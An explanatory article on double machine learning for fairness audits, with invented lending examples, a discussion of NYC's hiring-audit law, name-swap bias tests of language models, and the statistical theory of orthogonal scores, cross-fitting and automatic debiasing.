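# Double machine learning and its use in fairness audits

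## What a fairness audit measures and why estimation is hard

A fairness audit measures how a decision-making system, such as a bank's credit model, a hiring tool, a court or a hospital, treats different groups of people. The result is a disparity, meaning a difference between groups in decisions, errors or outcomes, whatever its cause and whether or not it is fair. Some disparities can be calculated directly from records. Others depend on facts that no record contains, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid, so the auditor has to estimate them. Double machine learning (DML) is a statistical method for making such estimates. It uses flexible machine-learning models to adjust for the other recorded variables, and it estimates one number, or a few, with valid confidence intervals. Statisticians call each of these numbers a target parameter.

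Double machine learning comes from econometrics. Victor Chernozhukov, Denis Chetverikov, Mert Demirer, Esther Duflo, Christian Hansen and Whitney Newey gave the general theory in a 2016 preprint, *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. In January 2017, the same six wrote a short conference version, *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, which applied the theory to the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment. James Robins of Harvard joined as seventh author of the full paper, which *The Econometrics Journal* published in 2018.

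### A loan example

Suppose a bank wants to test a scoring model before relying on it. For one season it lends to all 2,000 applicants, records which of them the model would have approved, and waits to see who repays. The applicants fall into two groups of equal size. All the figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who repaid | 800 | 700 |
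| Repayers whom the model approved | 720 | 560 |
| Applicants who defaulted | 200 | 300 |
| Defaulters whom the model approved | 60 | 60 |

The model approved 78% of group A (780 people) and 62% of group B (620 people), a gap of 16 percentage points that doesn't account for whether applicants repaid. The true positive rate is the approval rate among people who repaid, which was 90% in group A (720 of 800) and 80% in group B (560 of 700). A creditworthy applicant in group B is therefore twice as likely to be refused as one in group A. The false positive rate, which is the approval rate among defaulters, is also higher in group A, at 30% compared with 20% in group B.

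Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. A score is calibrated for a group if, among members whom the model gives an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% do repay. Suppose 200 people in each group received that score, and 160 repaid in group A and 170 in group B. The score is then accurate for group A but too low for group B, where 85% repaid.

Each of these measures compares two averages, so estimating them doesn't require machine learning when decisions, outcomes and groups are all recorded. The uncertainty is also easy to calculate. The standard error of the approval gap is $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22/1000 + 0.62 \times 0.38/1000}$, or about 2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 20 points.

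These measures can conflict. If the bank adjusted the model until group B had group A's error rates, 90% and 30%, the model would approve 720 people in group B. An approval gap of 6 points would remain, and 87.5% of the approved borrowers in group B would repay, against 92.3% in group A. When groups repay at different rates and the model makes mistakes, equalising one measure generally makes another unequal. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and passing a test does not prove that a model is fair. The choice of measure is a moral and practical question that comes before any estimation.

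### When two averages are not enough

The arithmetic is not enough when the auditor wants to adjust for other characteristics, the decision changed the outcome, nobody recorded which group each person belongs to, or the system is not yet in use.

Adjustment is the most familiar of these. Suppose 700 people in group A have high incomes and 300 have low incomes, while in group B the numbers are reversed. Suppose also that the model approves 90% of high-income applicants and 50% of low-income applicants in both groups. These rates produce the totals above (630 plus 150 approvals in group A, 270 plus 350 in group B), but the gap among people with similar incomes is zero. Both figures are correct, because the 16-point gap measures the difference in overall approval rates and the adjusted gap measures how differently the model treats applicants with similar incomes. Whether to adjust for income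 is debatable, since income may itself be a product of discrimination.

The auditor can still work from a table when there is only one characteristic, but twenty yes-or-no characteristics make 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the bank has only 2,000 applicants. Almost every cell would be empty, so the auditor needs a model that uses data from similar applicants instead of identical ones.

Decisions can also hide or change the outcomes that an audit needs. An auditor could compute the error rates above only because the bank lent to everybody. Once the bank follows the model, it will never learn whether the 380 people it refuses in group B would have repaid. In child welfare, the decision can change the outcome itself, since an investigation may prevent the harm that a screening tool predicted. In both cases the auditor needs potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a person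 would have under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Every loan applicant has two, one with the loan and one without, and ordinary data show at most one.

If the data don't record people's group, as is often the case with race in lending, the auditor has to infer it from clues such as surname and address, and errors in the inference distort the estimated gap. A proposed system has not yet made any decisions to count, so the auditor has to use data from the old system to estimate what would have happened to the people whom the new one would treat differently. This is again a question about potential outcomes.

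### Comparing selection rates

Some audits compare only the two averages. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires this comparison for hiring software. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the audit is public and candidates have received notice. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio. In the loan example, group B's impact ratio is 62/78, or 0.795. US employment regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact, so the bank's model would fall just short of that threshold.

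The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes, and by November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

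An audit's result also depends on how the auditor pools the data, and better enforcement would not fix this weakness. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. Averaging across positions hid disparities that appeared when the researchers examined each position separately. By the four-fifths rule, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool disadvantaged their group. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, gave the example of a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The loan example has the opposite pattern, with a gap in the total and none within income bands. An impact ratio also cannot explain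 the disparities it flags, because selection rates don't account for who was qualified.

### Assigning identity at random

An auditor can run an experiment to test whether group identity itself affects a decision. In a classic 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same test on language models.

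*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) used this design to test five current language models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with 40,726 requests. The study took 12 name-free profiles in each of three domains (hiring, lending and medical triage) and combined every profile with 40 pairs of names chosen to signal race and gender. The models gave each applicant a score from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. Three domains, four group comparisons and three formats made 36 planned contrasts. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance alone, so the study applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons, after which none was significant.

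Such a test needs no adjustment for confounders, which are factors that influence both the thing under study and the outcome. In real applications, names go along with schools, neighbourhoods and work histories, which also affect the decision. Here the researchers put every name on every profile, so applications with Black names and applications with White names had the same content. Any systematic difference in the models' answers has to come from the name. When researchers cannot put every name on every profile, assigning names at random achieves the same balance on average. Auditors of software can also submit one profile under both names and see both potential outcomes, which Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do with human employers. Adjusting for controls in a randomised trial is unnecessary for reducing bias but may make the estimate more precise, as Chernozhukov and colleagues point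 out in the 2017 note.

A side experiment in the study shows how an unbalanced sample can distort a comparison. With reworded instructions, Black-named applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. Vohra and Ravikiran traced this to the subsample, in which the applications that happened to carry Black names had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. When they compared the groups on shared applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

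The evidence for the null result is stronger in some settings than in others. Black-named applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher, a difference that did not meet the corrected significance threshold but may not be zero. In hiring, an extension with more data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the 0.067 positions that an earlier study had reported for charitable aid. The test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size in lending and triage. Being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions. This estimate is larger than any demographic difference in rank, but the data cannot establish that the position effect is reliably larger. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reported a similar result for advice on treating pain, where none of the 1,386 comparisons in its second study remained significant after correction.

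A name-swap test cannot replace the loan table. It shows whether a decision-maker reacts to a signal of identity when everything else is held fixed, including neighbourhood and other proxies for race that may produce real disparities. A model could ignore names and still refuse twice as many creditworthy people in one group as in the other. To detect that, the auditor needs records of real people, whose circumstances were not assigned at random.

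### Adjusting observed data

In another version of the bank example, the bank never runs its trial season and follows the model from the start. The auditor wants to know what share of group B would repay if everyone received a loan. The file lists 620 approved borrowers, 560 of whom repaid, and 380 refused applicants, who have no repayment outcome.

Write $D=1$ for an approval, $X$ for the recorded characteristics, $Y$ for repayment and $Y(1)$ for the potential outcome under a loan. The target parameter is the average of $Y(1)$. Two assumptions connect it to the file. Unconfoundedness means that the recorded characteristics include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, so that among people with the same $X$, those whom the bank refused would have repaid as often as those it approved. Overlap means that people with any given characteristics could have received either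 decision, so that for every refused applicant there are comparable approved ones to learn from. Under both assumptions,

$$E[Y(1)] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid D=1, X]\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is the repayment rate among approved borrowers of each type, averaged over all applicants, both approved and refused. The bank can observe everything in it. This step is called identification, which means showing that, under stated assumptions, a target parameter could be computed from unlimited data of the kind available.

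The formula is reliable only when its assumptions hold, and the example was built to show this. Suppose the auditor observes only applicants' incomes. Among approved borrowers in group B, 252 of 270 with high incomes repaid (93.3%), as did 308 of 350 with low incomes (88%). Applying those rates to all 300 high-income and 700 low-income applicants gives 280 plus 616, or 896 repayers in 1,000. The true figure, known from the trial season, was 700. Unconfoundedness failed because the model had also used credit histories, which the auditor lacked, to reject the applicants most likely to default.

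If the auditor had every input that the model used, unconfoundedness would hold, because the decision depends on nothing else, but overlap would probably fail. A model with a fixed cut-off gives the same answer to everyone with the same inputs, so some types of applicant always receive a loan and others never do, which leaves no approved borrowers to compare with those who are always refused. Human decision-makers treat similar files differently, which helps overlap, but they do so partly because of things they saw or heard that never reached the file, which tends to violate unconfoundedness.

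Even where the assumptions are plausible, the inner average in the formula is hard to estimate because it relates repayment to perhaps hundreds of characteristics. This average, the expected outcome given the characteristics and the decision, is called the outcome regression. It is a nuisance function, meaning a function the auditor must estimate only as a step towards the target parameter. The other nuisance function that recurs in DML is the propensity score, the probability of receiving a decision given the characteristics. Overlap is a condition on the propensity score, which the 2017 note requires to stay a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1.

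Machine learning is good at fitting such functions, but Chernozhukov and colleagues showed in the 2016 preprint that inserting a fitted function into the formula can give badly wrong results. Learning algorithms are designed to smooth or shrink their estimates to keep them stable, and they also fit noise in the training data. Both can bias the estimate of the target parameter, and the usual confidence interval is then centered on the wrong number. DML removes these biases with orthogonality and cross-fitting, but neither corrects for credit history missing from the data. With a million applicants instead of a thousand, the auditor who knew only incomes would still estimate group B's repayment rate at close to 90%, with a much narrower confidence interval.

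## How double machine learning works

The partially linear model is the simplest setting in which to see how orthogonality and cross-fitting work, and Chernozhukov and colleagues use it as their lead example. It has two equations:

$$Y = D\theta + g(X) + U, \qquad E[U \mid X, D] = 0,$$

$$D = m(X) + V, \qquad E[V \mid X] = 0.$$

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank charges group B more interest than group A on similar loans. $Y$ is a borrower's interest rate, $D$ is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and $X$ holds the recorded characteristics. The target parameter $\theta$ is the gap in interest rates between the two groups among borrowers with the same characteristics. The function $g$ describes how the characteristics affect the rate and can have any shape, and $U$ is the remainder. In the second equation, which relates group membership to the characteristics,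 $m(X)$ is the share of group B among borrowers with characteristics $X$, and $V$ is the difference between a borrower's actual membership (0 or 1) and that share. Both $g$ and $m$ are nuisance functions.

The model assumes that $\theta$ is the same for everybody, an assumption that the more general score for average treatment effects does not require. If $D$ is a decision and unconfoundedness holds, $\theta$ is the causal effect of that decision. In this example, nobody assigned borrowers to groups, so $\theta$ is only an adjusted difference, and it depends on which characteristics the auditor includes in $X$.

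### Regularization bias

It is not enough to train a model to predict interest rates from the characteristics, subtract its predictions from the actual rates, and compare the remainders in the two groups. An invented example shows how this fails. Suppose half of all borrowers have a poor credit history. Group B makes up 70% of these borrowers and 30% of borrowers with a good history. The bank charges 8% to everyone with a poor history and 5% to everyone else, whatever their group, so $\theta$ is zero.

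Now suppose the learning algorithm shrinks the effect of credit history from 3 points to 2, so it predicts 7.5% and 5.5%. Borrowers with a poor history pay 0.5 points more than predicted, and the others pay 0.5 points less. Since 70% of group B has a poor history, its average remainder is $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ points. Group A's is −0.2, so the auditor reports a gap of 0.4 points when there is none.

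Regularization bias is the error that the algorithm's shrinkage causes in the estimate of the target parameter. A larger sample lets the algorithm shrink less, but the bias falls too slowly.

To see why, suppose the auditor fits $\hat g$ on one half of the data and estimates $\theta$ from the $n$ borrowers in the other half. Leaving out the constant term to keep the algebra short, the least-squares estimate is

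$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i D_i\,(Y_i - \hat g(X_i))}{\sum_i D_i^2}.$$

Substituting the model's equation for $Y_i$ and multiplying the error by $\sqrt n$ gives

$$\sqrt n(\hat\theta - \theta) = \frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i D_i U_i}{\frac1n\sum_i D_i^2} + \frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i D_i\,(g(X_i) - \hat g(X_i))}{\frac1n\sum_i D_i^2}.$$

The fraction with $U_i$ is sampling noise, which averages zero and whose distribution approaches a normal curve of fixed width as the sample grows. The fraction with $g - \hat g$ is the bias. Its terms do not average zero, because shrinkage shifts predictions systematically and group membership is related to the same characteristics. If the typical error in $\hat g$ is $n^{-\varphi}$, summing $n$ such terms and dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives a bias of size $\sqrt n \times n^{-\varphi}$. For flexible learners $\varphi$ is usually below 1/2, so the bias grows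 without limit as $n$ increases.

If $\varphi = 0.3$ and we ignore constants, the scaled bias is $n^{0.2}$, which is about 6.3 for 10,000 borrowers and 15.8 for a million. The bias itself shrinks from about 0.063 to 0.016. But the sampling noise, of order $1/\sqrt n$, shrinks faster, from 0.01 to 0.001, so the confidence interval narrows around a biased estimate.

### Regressing residuals on residuals

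The remedy starts from a different prediction task. Let $\ell(X) = E[Y \mid X]$ be the average interest rate among borrowers with characteristics $X$, in both groups together. According to the model, $\ell(X) = \theta m(X) + g(X)$. Subtracting this from the equation for $Y$ gives

$$Y - \ell(X) = \theta\,(D - m(X)) + U.$$

The function $g$ has dropped out. The auditor trains one model to predict interest rates from the characteristics and another to predict group membership from the same characteristics, which is why the method has "double" in its name. Subtracting the predictions leaves an outcome residual $\hat R_i = Y_i - \hat\ell(X_i)$ and a treatment residual $\hat V_i = D_i - \hat m(X_i)$ for each borrower. The estimate is the slope from regressing outcome residuals on treatment residuals:

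$$\check\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat V_i \hat R_i}{\sum_i \hat V_i^2}.$$

In ordinary linear regression, this procedure gives the same coefficient as a single regression with all the controls. This result is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) uses to motivate the flexible version.

The last step is simple enough to do by hand. Here are four borrowers from another invented bank, with outcome residuals in percentage points:

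| Borrower | Group | Predicted probability of group B | Treatment residual | Outcome residual | Product | Squared treatment residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 4 | A | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | | | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The slope is 1.64/0.82 = 2, so members of group B pay 2 points more than similar members of group A.

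This estimate is less sensitive to errors in the models. Write $\Delta_\ell = \hat\ell - \ell$ and $\Delta_m = \hat m - m$ for those errors. Then $\hat V = V - \Delta_m$ and $\hat R = \theta V + U - \Delta_\ell$, and some algebra gives

$$\check\theta - \theta = \frac{\sum_i \big[\,V_iU_i - V_i(\Delta_\ell - \theta\Delta_m) - U_i\Delta_m + \Delta_m(\Delta_\ell - \theta\Delta_m)\,\big]}{\sum_i \hat V_i^2},$$

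with each error evaluated at $X_i$. The product $V_iU_i$ is sampling noise. The terms that multiply $V_i$ or $U_i$ by a model error average zero, provided the models come from other people's data, because $V$ and $U$ average zero at every value of $X$. Only $\Delta_m(\Delta_\ell - \theta\Delta_m)$ leaves a bias, and it is a product of two errors.

In the credit-history example, suppose the second model also shrinks its predictions, putting group B's shares at 60% and 40% instead of 70% and 30%. An error in one model now affects the estimated gap only in combination with an error in the other. For borrowers with a poor history, the treatment residual averages 0.1 and the outcome residual 0.5. For the rest, both averages have the opposite sign, so the product of the averages is 0.05 in both cases. Dividing this by the average squared treatment residual, 0.22, gives an estimated gap of about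 0.23 points, compared with the naive estimate of 0.4. If better models halve every error, the naive gap halves to 0.2, while the residual-based gap falls to 0.06, about a quarter of its earlier value.

The same arithmetic applies to rates. If both errors shrink as $n^{-0.3}$, the scaled bias is at most of order $\sqrt n \times n^{-0.3} \times n^{-0.3} = n^{-0.1}$, which falls as the sample grows:

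| Scaled bias, ignoring constants | 10,000 borrowers | 1,000,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate, error of $n^{-0.3}$ | 6.3 | 15.8 |
| Residuals on residuals, both errors $n^{-0.3}$ | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Residuals on residuals, both errors $n^{-0.2}$ | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Multiplying the two errors helps only if both models are reasonably accurate. In the last row, where the errors are $n^{-0.2}$, the bias still shrinks more slowly than the noise as the sample grows. Even in the favourable case, a sample a hundred times larger reduces the scaled bias by only about a third.

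Chernozhukov and colleagues also give a version that keeps $g$ and uses the treatment residual in place of $D$: $\sum_i \hat V_i(Y_i - \hat g(X_i)) / \sum_i \hat V_i D_i$. Its bias depends on the product of the errors in $\hat m$ and $\hat g$. The version with $\ell$ is easier to use because an auditor can learn $\ell$ by predicting $Y$ from $X$, whereas learning $g$ requires separating it from $\theta$.

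### Overfitting bias

The argument above assumed that the models were trained on other borrowers' data. If the auditor trains $\hat g$ on the same borrowers whose residuals enter the final regression, each prediction depends partly on that borrower's own interest rate. The model's errors are then related to $V$ and $U$, and terms that should average to zero no longer do, which causes overfitting bias.

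An artificial learner in the 2018 article by Chernozhukov and colleagues shows that even a very accurate model can cause it. For every observation in its training data, the learner returns

$$\hat g(X_i) = g(X_i) + \frac{Y_i - g(X_i)}{N^{1/2-\epsilon}},$$

where $N$ is the sample size and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prediction is the true function plus a small fraction of the person's own deviation from it. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 10,000 observations, that fraction is 2.5%. The errors shrink almost as fast as the error in a simple average, which is better than real learners usually manage.

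Subtracting these predictions from the same people's outcomes leaves $0.975 \times (Y_i - g(X_i))$. This removes 2.5% of everything that $g$ does not explain, including 2.5% of the effect $\theta D_i$, so the estimate of $\theta$ is 2.5% too small on average, even if the auditor knows $m$ exactly. With a million observations the estimate is only 0.4% too small, but the bias has fallen by a factor of only about six, while the sampling noise has fallen by a factor of ten. The ratio of bias to noise grows as $N^\epsilon$.

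Splitting the sample solves this problem. A model trained on one half of the data is a fixed function when applied to the other half. Since $V_i$ averages zero at every $X_i$, the sum $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i V_i(\hat g(X_i) - g(X_i))$ over that other half averages zero too. Its variance is proportional to the mean squared error of $\hat g$, which goes to zero as the model improves.

Before this, theorists usually controlled such sums with Donsker conditions, which limit the complexity of the functions a learner may return. These conditions exclude even a linear model if its number of variables grows with the sample. Some learners work without splitting, but under stricter requirements. One example is the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. If $s_g$ and $s_m$ are the numbers of variables that matter for $g$ and $m$, then, ignoring logarithms, the lasso needs $s_g^2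 + s_m^2$ to be much smaller than $N$ without splitting, but only $s_g s_m$ to be much smaller than $N$ with it. With a million observations, 2,000 relevant variables in $g$ and 5 in $m$, the sum of squares is about 4 million and the product is 10,000, so only the condition with splitting is plausible.

### Cross-fitting

Using half the data to train models and half to estimate $\theta$ wastes information. Cross-fitting avoids this by rotating the halves, or more generally $K$ parts called folds, so that every observation contributes to both tasks. For the partially linear model, the procedure is:

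1. Divide the observations at random into $K$ folds of about equal size. With 10,000 borrowers and $K=5$, each fold has 2,000.
2. Set one fold aside and train $\hat\ell$ and $\hat m$ on the other folds, here 8,000 borrowers.
3. Use these models to predict the outcome and the treatment for everyone in the fold set aside, and subtract the predictions to get residuals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has had its turn.
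5. Pool the residuals from all folds and regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of $\theta$.
6. Calculate the standard error from the same residuals.

Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds usually worked better than two, because each model then has more data to learn from. They generally recommend pooling the folds to estimate $\theta$ once, which is more stable than estimating it separately in each fold and averaging the results. The folds must be independent of each other, so if the file contains several loans per borrower, the auditor should keep all of a borrower's loans in one fold.

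In a finite sample, the estimate depends somewhat on the random split. An auditor can repeat the whole procedure with new splits and report the median estimate. The uncertainty should then include the variation between splits. In the 2017 note, Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest adding each estimate's squared distance from the median to its variance, then taking the median of the resulting standard errors.

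Cross-fitting also produces predictions for people whose data the models were not trained on. Ahrens and colleagues recommend using these to check how well each model predicts. Poor predictions from either model are a warning, but good predictions do not prove that the models are accurate enough for the theory to apply.

### Neyman orthogonality

The residual-on-residual regression is one case of a general principle. Many target parameters are the solution to an equation of the form

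$$E[\psi(W; \theta_0, \eta_0)] = 0,$$

where $W$ is the data for one person, $\theta_0$ is the true target parameter and $\eta_0$ stands for the true nuisance functions. The formula $\psi$ is called a score. Several scores may have the same solution when the nuisance functions are exactly right and yet react very differently when they are slightly wrong.

A score is Neyman orthogonal if small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order effect on its average. Formally, take any candidate $\eta$ from a set that contains the estimated functions with high probability, move a fraction $r$ of the way from the truth towards it, and require that

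$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\, E\big[\psi(W;\theta_0,\ \eta_0 + r(\eta - \eta_0))\big]\Big|_{r=0} = 0.$$

The naive approach uses the score $(Y - D\theta - g(X))D$. If the error in $g$ is $\Delta_g(X)$, the derivative is $-E[\Delta_g(X)D]$, or equivalently $-E[\Delta_g(X)m(X)]$. This is generally not zero. For the residual-on-residual score, $\{Y - \ell(X) - \theta(D - m(X))\}(D - m(X))$, the derivative is

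$$E\big[-\Delta_\ell(X)V - \Delta_m(X)(Y - \ell_0(X)) + 2\theta_0\Delta_m(X)V\big] = 0.$$

Each term vanishes because it multiplies a function of $X$ by a residual that averages zero at every $X$. What remains depends on the squares and products of the errors. In the credit-history example, models with errors one-tenth as large as the original ones give a naive gap of 0.04 points and a residual-based gap of about 0.002.

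An auditor can often make a non-orthogonal score orthogonal by adding a correction that comes from the influence function, a formula for how much each observation moves an estimate. For the naive score, the correction is $-m(X)(Y - D\theta - g(X))$. Adding it gives $(D - m(X))(Y - D\theta - g(X))$, the orthogonal score that keeps $g$.

### Confidence intervals and the product-rate condition

For the partially linear model, Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that the cross-fitted estimate $\tilde\theta$ is approximately normal in large samples:

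$$\frac{\sqrt N(\tilde\theta - \theta_0)}{\sigma} \to N(0,1), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{E[V^2U^2]}{(E[V^2])^2}.$$

A 95% confidence interval is therefore $\tilde\theta \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt N$. Apart from technical conditions on the data, the theorem requires both models to approach the truth as the sample grows, and their errors to satisfy

$$\|\hat m - m_0\| \times \big(\|\hat m - m_0\| + \|\hat\ell - \ell_0\|\big) \ll N^{-1/2},$$

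where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean squared error and $\ll$ means that the left side becomes negligible relative to the right. This is the product-rate condition. It holds if both errors shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 observations and about 0.03 for a million. A very accurate $\hat m$ can make up for a poor $\hat\ell$, but not the other way round, because the error in $\hat m$ also appears squared. The version with $g$ has a symmetrical condition, so either model can compensate for the other. In a randomised experiment the researcher knows $m$ exactly, and the outcome model only has to improve with more data, at any speed.

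The standard error does not need an adjustment for having estimated $\ell$ and $m$. An auditor who knew both functions would have an estimation error of approximately

$$\sqrt N(\tilde\theta - \theta_0) \approx \frac{1}{E[V^2]}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i V_iU_i.$$

Estimating the nuisance functions adds terms that contain one model error and terms that contain two. Orthogonality and cross-fitting together make the single-error terms negligible, and the product-rate condition makes the two-error terms negligible. The variance is then the same as if the nuisance functions were known, and the standard error is the usual robust one for a regression of one set of residuals on the other: $\sqrt{\sum_i \hat V_i^2\hat U_i^2}\,/\sum_i \hat V_i^2$. For the four borrowers above, a slope of 2 leaves errors of 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0082}/0.82$, or 0.11. Four borrowers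 are far too few for the normal approximation, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

The formula also implies that the standard error becomes very large when the characteristics predict group membership almost perfectly, because $V$ is then close to zero for nearly everyone. This is how the overlap problem appears in the partially linear model. If one neighbourhood contains only members of group A and another only members of group B, an auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood cannot compare members of the two groups within either one.

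The product-rate condition is the weakest part of the guarantee in practice because it depends on how far a fitted model is from the true function, which nobody observes. In 2018, Chernozhukov and colleagues wrote that many machine-learning methods can reach $N^{-1/4}$ under assumptions about the structure of the problem, for example that only a few variables matter. Ahrens and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 introduction, writing that many of the published guarantees do not cover standard software with default settings and that some tree-based methods may converge very slowly. No known method reaches the required rate if a function depends on many variables in an unrestricted way.

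### Older ideas and what DML added

Both ingredients of DML are much older than the method. Jerzy Neyman introduced orthogonal scores in 1959 to test hypotheses in models with a fixed number of parameters. Peter Robinson used the residual-on-residual approach for the partially linear model in 1988, and Whitney Newey showed in 1994 how to correct scores for the estimation of unknown functions. The score that DML uses for average treatment effects comes from James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky's 1995 work on missing data.

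Sample splitting also predates DML. In 1982 Peter Bickel used a small part of the sample to estimate nuisance functions, and in 1986 Anton Schick extended the idea to two equal halves. Economists split samples in the 1990s to reduce bias in studies with many instrumental variables. Before the first DML preprint appeared, Robins and co-authors had combined machine learning, sample splitting and a partially linear model in research on the effects of pollution.

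DML's main contribution was to combine these pieces into one general procedure with a theorem that does not depend on the choice of learner. Earlier results typically covered one kind of estimator or limited its complexity through Donsker conditions. With DML, a researcher can use a random forest, a neural network or a combination of methods, as long as the errors shrink fast enough.

The method most similar to DML is targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which Daniel Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins introduced in 1999 and Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin generalised in 2006. Both methods start with machine-learning estimates of the nuisance functions and rely on an orthogonal score. DML leaves the fitted outcome model unchanged and adds a correction to the final estimate. Targeted maximum likelihood instead adjusts the outcome model until the average correction is zero, then calculates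 the target parameter from the adjusted predictions.

The difference between DML and targeted maximum likelihood matters most when the target parameter has natural limits. Suppose an outcome model predicts an average repayment rate of 97% and the DML correction adds 5 percentage points, giving an impossible estimate of 102%. Targeted maximum likelihood can adjust the predictions on a scale that keeps each one between 0 and 100%, so their average stays in that range too. Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh (2021) point out in *A Simple and General Debiased Machine Learning Theorem with Finite Sample Guarantees* that DML is simpler to compute because it doesn't require repeated updating of the model. Sample splitting is useful in both approaches, and van der Laan and Zheng described a version for targeted maximum likelihood in 2011.

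### Automatic debiasing

Orthogonal scores need a correction term, and for an unusual target parameter its formula may be hard to derive or may require dividing by very small estimated probabilities. Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh (2020), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning of Causal and Structural Effects*, showed how to learn the correction from the data instead. Their method covers target parameters of the form $\theta_0 = E[q(W,\gamma_0)]$, where $\gamma_0$ is an outcome regression and $q$ is a known formula that is linear in it. For the share of applicants who would repay if everyone received a loan, $q$ is simply the predicted repayment under a loan. Here $X$ includes the decision as well as the other characteristics. If the average of $q$ changes only slightly when $\gamma$ changes slightly, there is a weighting function $\alpha_0$, the Riesz representer, such that

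$$E[q(W,\gamma)] = E[\alpha_0(X)\gamma(X)] \quad \text{for every } \gamma \text{ with finite variance}.$$

The orthogonal score is then $q(W,\gamma) + \alpha(X)(Y - \gamma(X)) - \theta$. Its average at the true $\theta_0$ is exactly $-E[(\alpha - \alpha_0)(\gamma - \gamma_0)]$, again a product of two errors. The average is zero if either $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ is correct, so the score is doubly robust.

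To find $\alpha_0$, the computer minimises the average of $\alpha(X)^2 - 2q(W,\alpha)$. This is equivalent to minimising the squared distance from $\alpha_0$, but it requires only the formula $q$. In the loan example from the previous section, the model approved 62% of group B. Suppose for simplicity that approval was random and the auditor looks for a single weight $a$ for approved borrowers. The auditor then minimises $0.62a^2 - 2a$, which gives $a = 1/0.62$, or about 1.61. This weight is correct because each approved borrower represents about 1.61 applicants, and the auditor did not need to know in advance that it would be the inverse of a probability. With many characteristics, a lasso or a neural network can minimise the same kind of average.

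The 2021 paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues uses this structure to bound the distance between the estimate's actual distribution and a normal curve for any given sample size. One term in the bound is the square root of the product of $n$ and the two models' mean squared errors, so the bound has the same trade-off between the models. The bound shows which quantities matter in a finite sample, but an auditor cannot calculate it from the data alone because the true errors are unknown.

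Automatic debiasing has two established ways to learn the Riesz representer directly. *Two Approaches to Direct Estimation of Riesz Representers* (Bruns-Smith, 2026) showed that they give identical results for some simple models but can differ for the lasso and neural networks. *Debiased Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and Fang, 2026) established the conditions under which the data determine the representer, and extended the method to outcome models that rely on instrumental variables. This version can also impose known shapes, for example that a function never decreases, which makes estimates more precise if the restriction is true. *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (Waagepetersen, Risom and colleagues, 2026) studied neural networks that first compress the characteristics into a smaller summary. It proved that the estimate is more precise if the summary keeps what predicts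 the outcome and discards information that predicts only the representer.

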